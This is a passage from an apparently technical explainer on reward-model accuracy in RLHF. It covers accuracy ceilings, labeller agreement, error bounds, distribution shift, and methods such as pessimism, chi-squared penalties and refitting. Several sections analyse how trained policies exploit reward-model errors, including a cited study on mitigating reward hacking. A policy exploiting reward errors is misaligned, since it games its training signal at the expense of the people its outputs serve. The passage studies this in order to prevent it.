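where 1(wrong sign) equals 1 if Δ̂ and Δ* have opposite signs and 0 if they agree. An estimate of exactly zero forces a coin toss and counts as half a wrong sign.

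A wrong sign lowers accuracy on a pair by 91 points when |Δ*| = 3, by 46 points when |Δ*| = 1 and by only 10 points when |Δ*| = 0.2. In the earlier example with a wide pair and a close pair, Model 2 had the wrong sign on the close pair, where Δ* = 0.2. Half of the new comparisons used that pair, so Model 2's overall accuracy was five points lower.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on how far apart the responses are in true reward. If the differences follow a normal distribution around zero, the ceiling is 67.5% for a standard deviation of 1, 77.8% for 2 and 83.6% for 3. An accuracy of 75% would be impossible in the first case, close to the ceiling in the second and well below it in the third.

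### From the error to the shortfall

Δ̂ can have the wrong sign only if it lies on the other side of zero from Δ*, which requires an error of at least |Δ*|. Since tanh(x/2) is never more than x/2 for positive x, a wrong sign costs at most half the error on that pair. Therefore

shortfall ≤ ½ E|Δ̂ − Δ*|.

The root-mean-square error is at least as large as the mean absolute error, so half of it is also a valid bound.

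The bound is nearly exact if every true difference is 0.2 and every estimate is just below zero, when both sides of the inequality are about 10 points. Usually the shortfall is much smaller, because most errors occur on pairs whose true difference is too large for the error to reverse the predicted preference. The next table assumes that true differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and that errors are normally distributed and independent of them.

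| Standard deviation of the error in Δ | Half the mean absolute error | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 19.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 1 | 39.9 points | 3.9 points |

Halving small errors in Δ̂ cuts the shortfall in accuracy to about a quarter, because half as many pairs flip and each flip lowers accuracy by half as much. Four times as many comparisons would halve the random error, so accuracy can approach its ceiling much faster than Δ̂ approaches Δ*.

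A bound that holds for every pair gives a guarantee of the same kind. Let w be the confidence width and ρ the residual term, and suppose that no error exceeds w + ρ. Only pairs with |Δ*| of at most w + ρ can then have the wrong sign, and each costs at most tanh((w + ρ)/2), so

shortfall ≤ tanh((w + ρ)/2) · P(|Δ*| ≤ w + ρ).

If w + ρ = 0.2 and 20% of pairs have a reward gap of at most 0.2, the shortfall in accuracy is at most 0.0997 × 0.2, or about 2 percentage points. If the whole 0.2 is residual, collecting more comparisons does not lower this bound.

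A reward model can be poor even when its shortfall is small. In the earlier worked example with 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the true differences have a root-mean-square size of only 0.1, so the ceiling is 52.0%. Without the norm limit, the estimates have a standard error of 0.20 and the expected accuracy is about 50.9%. The shortfall is 1.1 points, but a coin toss would reach 50%, so the reward model has gained less than half of the 2 points available. The lemma's bound of 0.52 on the root-mean-square error would allow a shortfall of 26 points, although even a model with every sign wrong would fall short by only 4.

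### When an error bound settles the sign

If the error on a pair is at most w + ρ, then Δ* lies between Δ̂ − (w + ρ) and Δ̂ + (w + ρ). We can be sure that the estimate has the right sign only if

|Δ̂| > w + ρ.

Suppose w + ρ = 0.2. An estimate of 0.5 puts Δ* between 0.3 and 0.7, so between 57% and 67% of people prefer the favoured response. An estimate of 0.15 puts Δ* between −0.05 and 0.35, so its sign is uncertain. If the estimate has the wrong sign, Δ* is at least −0.05, and the wrong sign lowers preference accuracy on that pair by at most 2.5 percentage points.

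This gives a bound on the shortfall that developers can compute without knowing any true difference. The bound is an average over all pairs, where each pair with |Δ̂| below w + ρ contributes tanh((w + ρ − |Δ̂|)/2) and the rest contribute zero. If 20% of the estimates lie within 0.2 of zero and are evenly spread there, the bound is 1 point.

If the worked example had a million comparisons, a 95% interval based on the standard error would extend 0.039 either way and settle the sign of the true difference for about 70% of pairs. The lemma's width would be 0.52, more than five times the typical true difference, and would settle the sign for almost none. The two widths aren't entirely comparable, because the lemma covers all pairs at once, while the narrower intervals miss the true difference for about one pair in twenty.

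Liu and colleagues review how such intervals follow from the approximately normal distribution of the estimated weights. They consider keeping the intervals valid largely an open problem when comparisons are chosen adaptively, annotators differ and the language model keeps producing new responses. The intervals also contain no residual term, so they don't account for errors like the one in the earlier example with the blunt and polite responses.

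### High accuracy with a large error

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. For example, multiplying exactly correct rewards by ten keeps accuracy at its maximum, although each difference between rewards is then off by nine times its true value. Sriraman and Block prove in a lemma that such errors can be arbitrarily large. The lemma requires unbounded rewards, because a cap on the scores also caps the error.

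Accuracy does give some information about the error. If the reward is linear and the feature differences between paired responses cover every direction, a model that gets the sign of every reward difference right must have a weight vector pointing in the same direction as the true one. Only its length can be wrong, and a developer could estimate the length from a modest set of new labels by rescaling the scores to minimise cross-entropy loss. But this requires every sign to be right, including those of near-ties, which hardly affect accuracy.

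### A small error with many wrong signs

In another lemma, Sriraman and Block show that the converse also fails by constructing a reward model with a tiny squared error that misorders a fixed share of pairs. Suppose one response in ten is excellent and the rest are ordinary, and the ordinary ones have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The model estimates each response's reward as its true reward plus or minus 0.2, at random.

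Both responses are ordinary in 81% of pairs. In half of those, the two errors have opposite signs and outweigh the true difference, so the estimated order is correct at most half the time. The reward model therefore misorders at least 20% of all pairs. Shrinking the errors and the range of ordinary rewards by the same factor doesn't change this share.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, misordering 20% of pairs lowers accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, because the average true difference in those pairs is only 0.033. If the errors and the range are ten times smaller, the accuracy shortfall drops to 0.03 points, but the share of misordered pairs stays at 20%.

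The "pairwise error" in Sriraman and Block's theorems is this share of misordered pairs, adjusted for ties. They draw two responses from the same language model and give each reward function a 1, ½ or 0 if it scores the first response higher than, equal to or lower than the second. The pairwise error is the average absolute difference between the results for the estimated and true rewards. A misordered near-tie counts as much as a misordered pair with a large reward gap, whereas the accuracy shortfall weights each pair by tanh(|Δ*|/2). On the same pairs, the shortfall therefore can't exceed the pairwise error but can be far smaller.

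The definition of pairwise error doesn't involve human labels. A perfect reward model has a pairwise error of zero even if it mispredicts a quarter of human choices because the accuracy ceiling is 75%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a benchmark accuracy of 75% as a pairwise error of 25% when applying the theorems. One label per pair isn't enough to measure the pairwise error.

### Why few near-ties speed up learning

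Near-ties are the pairs on which small errors change signs, so the number of near-ties controls how quickly a reward model's choices improve. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) express this as a margin condition. They consider a fixed list of possible responses and compare the best response to each prompt with each alternative. The condition requires that the share of prompts where people choose the best response with probability of at most ½ + t is no more than

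c · t^(α/(1−α)),

for a constant c and every t between 0 and ½. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. Near 0 the condition allows any number of near-ties, at ½ it limits their share in proportion to t, and near 1 it allows hardly any. Under the Bradley-Terry model a reward gap of t raises the choice probability by at most t/4 above one half, so the same kind of limit applies to the true reward gaps.

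They measure the quality of choices by the regret, which is the average true reward lost by picking the response with the highest estimate. With two responses per prompt, the regret is E[|Δ*| · 1(wrong sign)], at least twice the accuracy shortfall. If S is the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, their theorem bounds the regret by a constant times

S^(1/(3−2α)).

Without the margin condition, the theorem's exponent is 1/3. With two responses, this is weaker than the bound that the accuracy argument gives directly. A wrong choice never loses more reward than the error in Δ, so the regret is at most the mean absolute error, which is of order S^(1/2) even without a condition on near-ties. The theorem improves on this bound only when α exceeds ½.

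We can sharpen the bound by using the same observation inside the proof. We split the pairs at a threshold η. A wrong choice on a pair with a gap below η loses at most η in reward, and the margin condition limits the share of such pairs. On pairs with larger gaps, a wrong choice requires an error above η and loses no more reward than that error, which is at most the squared error divided by η. Choosing η to balance the two parts gives an exponent of 1/(2−α). The published proof instead allows each wrong choice on a pair with a larger gap to lose the largest possible reward.

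The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve each bound on the regret, assuming S falls in proportion to 1/n, as in the linear model. The last column also assumes that no pair's error exceeds a limit that shrinks as 1/√n.

| Share of prompts with a gap below t | α | Luo and colleagues | Sharper argument | Same error limit for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
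| At most proportional to t | ½ | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| At most proportional to t² | ⅔ | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Fewer near-ties help in every column. The effect is larger for neural networks, where the bound on S falls much more slowly than 1/n. With ten inputs and a true reward that is smooth of order 2, halving the regret bound of Luo and colleagues takes about 2 million times as many comparisons at α = 0 and about 16,000 times as many at α = ½. The factor falls towards 128 as α approaches 1. These figures come from upper bounds, so real reward models may learn much faster.

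A related lemma shows that the rate at which the reward model picks the wrong response is at most a constant times S^(α/(3−2α)). At α = 0 the exponent is zero, so a small error does not guarantee that the model ranks responses correctly. This agrees with the example of the ordinary responses, where 81% of pairs remain near-ties however small the errors become. At α = ½ the exponent is ¼, so the bound goes to zero as S does, but slowly.

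#### What the simulations test

Luo and colleagues also trained networks on simulated choices between two responses. Each prompt was a list of ten numbers, and the true reward difference was a sine function that varied between −4 and 4. In the first experiment, they used 16,384 training comparisons and networks 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep. Regret fell as networks grew and rose again for the largest ones, but it was close to its minimum across a broad range of sizes.

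The second experiment kept one network size and made the labels more ambiguous. It replaced the true choice probability with a random number between 40% and 60% in 10% to 80% of the training comparisons. As this share grew, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between runs.

This shows that nearly random labels do harm, but it doesn't test the margin condition directly, because the true reward gaps, and so the share of true near-ties, stayed the same throughout. The altered labels favour neither response on average, so with unlimited data they would shrink the fitted differences towards zero without changing their signs. The regret rises because the labels contain less information. With 80% of comparisons altered, the average label favours the better response only a fifth as strongly, so it takes about 25 times as many comparisons to tell which response in a close pair is better.

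Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. Their experiment supports removing comparisons with careless labels, but it gives less reason to remove pairs whose responses really are about equally good. Labels on those pairs are noisy but not misleading about the true preference probability.

Removing close pairs from a test set, by contrast, raises the ceiling on accuracy and makes every reasonable model look more accurate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies preferences about how assistants use remembered facts about a user, tested models only on comparisons where the person found one response "much" better. This was reasonable because people were inconsistent about the rest, but accuracy on such a subset isn't comparable with accuracy on all pairs.

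### How often labellers agree

The ceiling depends on the true choice probabilities, which a single label per pair can't reveal. Many researchers therefore use agreement between human labellers as a stand-in. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this figure "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Its own model, which writes grading criteria for each question, reached 65.68%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

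The rate at which labellers agree is a lower bound on the highest accuracy any predictor can reach, because it is the accuracy we get by using one labeller's choice to predict another's. A perfect reward model does better than a second labeller because it always picks the response that most people prefer, while a labeller sometimes sides with the minority.

The agreement rate also limits the ceiling from above. Suppose a share p of people prefer response a, and let m = |2p − 1|. Two independent labellers agree with probability

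p² + (1 − p)² = ½(1 + m²),

while the best possible accuracy on the pair is ½(1 + m). Since m lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of m² and at most the square root of that average. If A is the overall agreement rate, then

A ≤ ceiling ≤ ½(1 + √(2A − 1)).

The ceiling equals A if, on each pair, people either all agree or split evenly. It reaches its upper limit if all pairs are equally hard. Neither bound assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

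If each test label is one expert's choice, an agreement rate of 71.4% puts the accuracy ceiling between 71.4% and 82.7%, so the rubric model falls 6 to 17 points short. If the labels are majority votes of three experts, they are less noisy and the ceiling could be as high as 92%. These figures don't establish that ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining error.

Assuming a distribution of true differences would narrow the range. If the differences are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, two labellers agree 58.7%, 69.7% and 77.0% of the time, respectively, which is 7 to 9 percentage points below the ceiling. An agreement rate of 71.4% would then correspond to a ceiling of about 79%.

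*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, checked new human labels against the original human labels for the same comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged a set of comparisons twice, three days apart. The table converts these agreement rates into ranges for the ceiling.

| Source | Repeated judgement | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
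| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Different experts | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, objective pairs | New human labels without AI tools | 81% | 81–89% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, subjective pairs | New human labels without AI tools | 76% | 76–86% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person after three days | 68.0% | 68–80% |

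The ranges are rough. The upper limits assume that both rounds of labels come from the same population and procedure, which may not hold for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The last row uses only 75 comparisons, so its agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 points. It also compares two judgements by the same person, who has the same tastes both times and may remember the first answer, so its ceiling applies to a predictor that knows whose choice it is predicting. Agreement in that study was 73.9% when the person had first found one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had found it "slightly" better, which is consistent with close pairs producing most of the noise.

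Other agreement rates don't fit the formula because of how the researchers collected them. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark that also concerns research reports, annotators' rankings agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after they discussed their differences, but labels that people settle by discussion aren't independent. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels instead of two. All three agreed on 39% of samples and two of the three on another 53%, so two annotators picked at random agree 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they guessed.

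*Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Some of these disagreements may be only about how much better one response is than the other, so the figure doesn't mean that experts pick the better response at random.

#### Estimating the ceiling from repeated labels

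Several labels for the same pair can be converted into choice shares, as Fang and colleagues did for MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging the larger share over all pairs would overestimate the accuracy ceiling when each pair has few labels. If three people choose at random, the larger share is always at least two thirds and averages 75%, although the true ceiling is 50%.

The error is visible in the data on research reports. The three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so the average majority share is 86%, which is above the maximum of 83% implied by their agreement rate.

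Two or three labels per pair determine only the average of m², so the range for the ceiling stays as wide as in the formula even with millions of pairs. A fourth label on each pair would also determine the average of m⁴ and narrow the range. Someone who wants to know how much better a reward model could become may learn more from additional labels on a few hundred test pairs than from the same number of labels on new pairs.

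### Testing on new comparisons

A held-out test measures accuracy without any of this theory. If a reward model predicts 75% of 1,000 new comparisons correctly, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/1,000) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 78%. The calculation doesn't require a linear reward, fixed features, the Bradley-Terry model or a limit on the true differences. It works equally well for a reward model with 100 parameters or 8 billion.

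A guarantee from the error bound needs far more data than the test. In the worked example, with 100 features and C = 1, using the lemma to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1.4 points through the root-mean-square error would take about 3.5 million training comparisons. The test estimates the accuracy but not the ceiling, so a developer can't use it to judge whether 75% is close to the best possible. The bound limits the gap between the two, but the ceiling itself remains unknown. A developer who labels the 1,000 test pairs twice can estimate the accuracy and also get a range for the ceiling.

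The test assumes that the comparisons are independent and that nobody used them to fit or select the reward model. A thousand comparisons taken from rankings of nine responses come from only about 28 rankings, so the true uncertainty could be much larger than 1.4 points. Reporting the best score among 20 equally good reward models overstates accuracy by about 2.6 points on average if the models' results vary independently. Models tested on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this bias.

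Two models are also easier to compare when they make many of the same mistakes. Suppose both have an accuracy of about 75% on the same 1,000 comparisons and predict different choices on 100 of them. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about 1.0 point, compared with 1.9 points if each had its own test set of the same size.

The average loss on the same comparisons can also reveal scores that are far too large, which accuracy misses. Errors on near-ties are much harder to find, because they barely affect either the loss or the accuracy.

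All these estimates apply to new comparisons from the same source. Liu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour once a language model has trained against the reward and produces different responses.

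## Pairs unlike the training comparisons

Developers use a reward model to select high-scoring responses or to train a model to produce them. Unlike the responses in a held-out test, these are not a random sample. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where the training comparisons include few similar responses.

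Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 99% of responses that resemble the training data and 2 for the other 1%. The root-mean-square error over all responses is then 0.22. Best-of-500 sampling selects a response from the 1% about nine times out of ten, and the selected response's score is too high by 2.2 on average, ten times the root-mean-square error. Removing every error on the 99% would lower the root-mean-square error only to 0.20 and hardly change the error in the selected response's score.

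### How much a policy can magnify the average error

A policy is a rule for choosing responses, such as a language model or best-of-N sampling. For each response, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced the training responses. The new policy's average error equals the average of ratio × error over the training responses, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its size is at most

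√(average of ratio²) × root-mean-square error.

The average of ratio² equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. For best-of-N sampling without ties, this average is N²/(2N − 1), or about 250 for N = 500. The bound in the example is therefore 3.5, not far above the actual value of 2.2.

The same argument applies to reward differences. If the prompts stay the same, the error in the policy's estimated improvement is at most √(χ²/2) times the root-mean-square error in Δ over randomly drawn training pairs.

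Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this inequality to bound the gap between a policy's measured performance and its true performance. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and split the gap into three parts:

- The sampling error comes from testing the policy on n prompts with K responses each.
- The reward-shift error is the magnified error of the reward model, bounded as above.
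- The clipping error arises because developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled log-ratios and cut off the extreme ones.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error is at most

(1 + 2βτ)[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))],

where τ is the clipping threshold. For 1,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 5%, this is 0.14. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 and the policy shifts as far as best-of-500 sampling does, the bound on the reward-shift error is 0.79. Testing the policy on more prompts reduces only the first number.

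If the prompts change as well as the policy, the two magnifying factors multiply. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting preference data closer to the policy's own responses, which reduces the magnification, but they don't derive how many labels this would take. They also acknowledge that the root-mean-square error in their bound usually can't be determined from pairwise labels.

### Four responses and one misleading label

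Zhu and colleagues (2023) show how selection can make maximum likelihood fail even with a linear reward and any number of comparisons. In their example, one prompt has four responses with two useful features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is always zero, and its weight is included only so that the weights sum to zero.) People make n comparisons, n − 1 between responses 1 and 2 and one between responses 2 and 3.

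People prefer response 3 to response 2, but in 27% of datasets the single label has the opposite order. The table shows the fitted rewards in that case for n = 10,000. The widths come from Lemma 3.1 with λ = 0, 95% confidence and the lemma's unknown constant set to 1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Confidence width | Fitted reward minus width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | **1.46** | 21.3 | −19.8 |
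| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 21.3 | −19.9 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 4 | (0, 1) | **0.1** | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The policy that maximises the fitted reward picks response 1 and loses 1.0 compared with response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help, so the expected loss stays near 0.27 for large n. The theorem states that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although the published proof covers only n above 500.

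A pessimistic policy maximises the fitted reward minus the confidence width. In the table, it picks response 3 and loses only 0.1. With the same constants, it typically switches to response 4 at around 45,000 comparisons, whatever the single label was. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

The pessimistic policy can find response 4, which appears in no comparison, because responses 4 and 3 differ by (0, 1), as responses 1 and 2 do.

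#### Why pessimism works, and when it doesn't

If the confidence bounds hold, then

true value of the chosen policy ≥ its pessimistic value ≥ pessimistic value of the best policy ≥ true value of the best policy − 2 × the best policy's width.

The loss is therefore at most twice the width of the best policy. The guarantee is weak if the best policy has poor coverage, but other policies can have very poor coverage without affecting it, because each policy is penalised for its width. Zhu and colleagues also show that when the best policy's coverage norm can be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/n).

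Coverage must be measured relative to a reference response, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. The table uses response 3 as the reference, so the width for response 3 is zero. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

The guarantee also requires bounded features and weights, which limit the reward differences. Without that limit, γ can be arbitrarily close to zero and the confidence width has no finite bound. The 2024 simulations mentioned earlier, in which the pessimistic estimate overfitted, had no such limit.

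Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and they point to approximations. AdvPO, discussed earlier, is a more recent attempt at one.

### Penalising the policy instead of the reward model

The regularisation terms discussed earlier change the fitted rewards, whereas the KL penalty applies later, when the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on fixed rewards. The penalty does not correct errors in Δ, but it limits how far the policy can move to exploit them. Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty as a practical substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

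Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak for this purpose. The ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β). If rewards lie between 0 and R, this factor can come close to exp(R/β), which is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

They add a chi-squared penalty, which changes the optimum to

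ratio + log ratio = r̂/β + a constant for the prompt,

where the ratio is again the new probability of a response divided by the old one. The KL penalty alone would give the same equation without the first term. For large ratios that term dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. It can't exceed 1 + R/β, or 11 in this example. The KL part remains because it keeps every probability above zero, which lets Huang and colleagues train the language model directly with a loss like DPO's. They call the method χPO.

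A larger β would also make the KL penalty stricter, but it would limit well-supported improvements too. The table compares the penalties on two prompts. On the first, a response that starts with a probability of 50% has a true reward 0.5 higher than the rest. On the second, a response that starts with a probability of 0.1% is no better than the rest, but the reward model overestimates its reward by 1.

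| Penalty | Probability of the better response | Probability of the overestimated response |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 99% | 96% |
| KL, β = 0.46 | 75% | 0.9% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.9% |

The choice of chi-squared also follows from the inequality at the start of this section. The magnified error depends on 1 + χ², so a χ² penalty discourages magnifying errors in the reward. KL can stay small while χ² is large. For best-of-500 sampling, the KL divergence is only 5.2, while 1 + χ² is 250.

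#### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues compares χPO's policy with any other policy π. If β suits π, the loss relative to π is at most a constant times

V·exp(2R)·√((1 + χ²) log(M/δ)/n).

Here M is the number of candidate policies, V bounds the size of the reward differences they imply, and χ² measures how far π lies from the starting policy. As with pessimism, only the policy used for comparison needs good coverage. The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the candidates include the optimum of the penalised objective. The factor exp(2R) acts much like 1/γ in the earlier bounds, and it rises from about 7 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

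They also construct a problem where no β works well for DPO. A safe response has probability 1/2 and reward 0.5. Two rare responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, each have probability 1/(2n). There is at least a 6% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the fit may swap their rewards. If it does and β is below 1/(2 log n), the KL-penalised policy puts too much weight on the bad response and loses at least 1/16 in expected reward. A larger β prevents this but keeps the policy too close to the reference policy on another prompt, where it loses at least a constant divided by log n.

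χPO can use β of order 1/√n. The bad response's probability then grows by a factor of order √n, which leaves it at only about 1/√n, and the loss shrinks at the same rate. Going from 1,000 to a million comparisons divides 1/√n by 32 but only halves 1/log n. As in the overfitting theorem for three options, the problem changes with n, because the rare responses get rarer as the dataset grows. The result therefore doesn't show that DPO improves this slowly on a fixed problem.

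Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows win rates averaged over three training runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | **56.5%** | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | **56.1%** | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | **48.0%** | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | **50.6%** | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | **52.8%** | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | **51.6%** | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO degrades far less than DPO with weak penalties and long training, but its best result is barely better. The comparison at equal β also favours χPO somewhat, because χPO regularises more strongly by adding the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

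Both penalties measure distance by probabilities and do not account for features that responses share. If the starting policy never produced response 4 in the earlier example, either penalty would rule it out, even though the comparisons determine its lead over response 3. Confidence widths based on features can use that information.

### Refitting the reward model to the policy's responses

Instead of restricting the policy, a developer can refit the reward model for the responses the policy now produces. The obvious way is to collect new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose reusing the old ones. They multiply the loss on each comparison by an importance weight,

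(ratio for the chosen response) × (ratio for the rejected response).

The weighted loss gives more weight to comparisons that the new policy is likely to produce. In expectation, it equals the ordinary loss on comparisons of the new policy's responses.

This helps when the reward model can't represent the true reward everywhere. In the earlier example, a medium answer is better than a short or a long one, but a reward of θ times length came to favour long answers. If the policy now writes only medium and long answers, the weighted fit converges to θ = −1 and correctly prefers the medium one. The refitted model is correct only for those two lengths, since it also ranks short answers above medium ones.

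If the model class does contain the true reward, both fits converge to it as comparisons accumulate, and the weights mainly add variance.

#### The variance that weights add

A few comparisons with large weights can dominate the fit. When the weights average 1, a common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of comparisons by dividing the actual number by the average squared weight. Each weight is a product of two ratios, so for two independently drawn responses the average squared weight is (1 + χ²)². For a shift as large as best-of-4 sampling, this is 5.2, so 140,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 27,000 equally weighted ones. For best-of-500, the average squared weight is about 63,000, and the effective number falls to about two.

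The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues shows the same problem. The excess loss on the new policy's responses is at most

W[4·complexity + C√(2 log(2/δ)/n)],

where W is the largest weight, C is the largest loss on one comparison, and the complexity term measures how well the model class can fit noise. That term also shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For best-of-4 sampling, W can reach 16, and offsetting it would take about 256 times as many comparisons if the bracket shrinks as 1/√n.

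To limit the variance, the language-model experiments raise the weights to the power of 0.001 and adjust them further towards equal weights. The power alone turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the refit uses nearly equal weights and can correct very little of the shift that the theory describes.

#### What the experiments measured

The method still produced large gains. It alternates between refitting the reward model and training the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On Reddit summaries, three rounds raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. On a chatbot dataset, the gains were only about three points. An existing reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so these figures don't measure human preferences.

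Each round also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one and resets part of the training algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on the Pythia model, with one run for each change.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the resets to the algorithm | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
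| Full method, three rounds | **71.7%** |

The new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The extra point from the two-round method could be chance, since the standard deviation between runs in the main experiment is two to three points. Changing the exponent on the weights from 0.001 to as much as 0.03 produced win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend.

A small two-dimensional simulation tests the weights better because it uses them at full strength. Its reward model has only four hidden units and can't represent the whole reward. Refitting made the model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

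#### Moving the KL reference without refitting

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward model fixed and moved only the KL reference. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no gain (82.5% before, 82.0% after). The Pythia result suggests that refitting the reward model may be unnecessary, although refitting might still help Qwen. The two studies used different training algorithms, so their win rates aren't directly comparable.

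If every round reaches its optimum, moving the reference doesn't limit how far training exploits errors in Δ. Each round adds Δ̂/β to the log odds, so three rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/3. But lowering β did not match the resets in the experiments, so the gain must come from how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum.

A possible explanation comes from the measurements. Late in each round, the policy gradient shrank and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell, although the reward model had not changed. The policy had apparently moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately. The researchers then penalised the size of the gradient directly, without a KL penalty. On the chatbot dataset, this gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% under a tuned KL penalty, with GPT-4.1 nano as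 the judge.

The theoretical argument is that a sharp peak in the estimated reward is probably an error if the true reward changes gradually. The proof assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. A small gradient also does not protect against the reward model overestimating a region of similar responses by the same amount, because the estimated reward is flat there.
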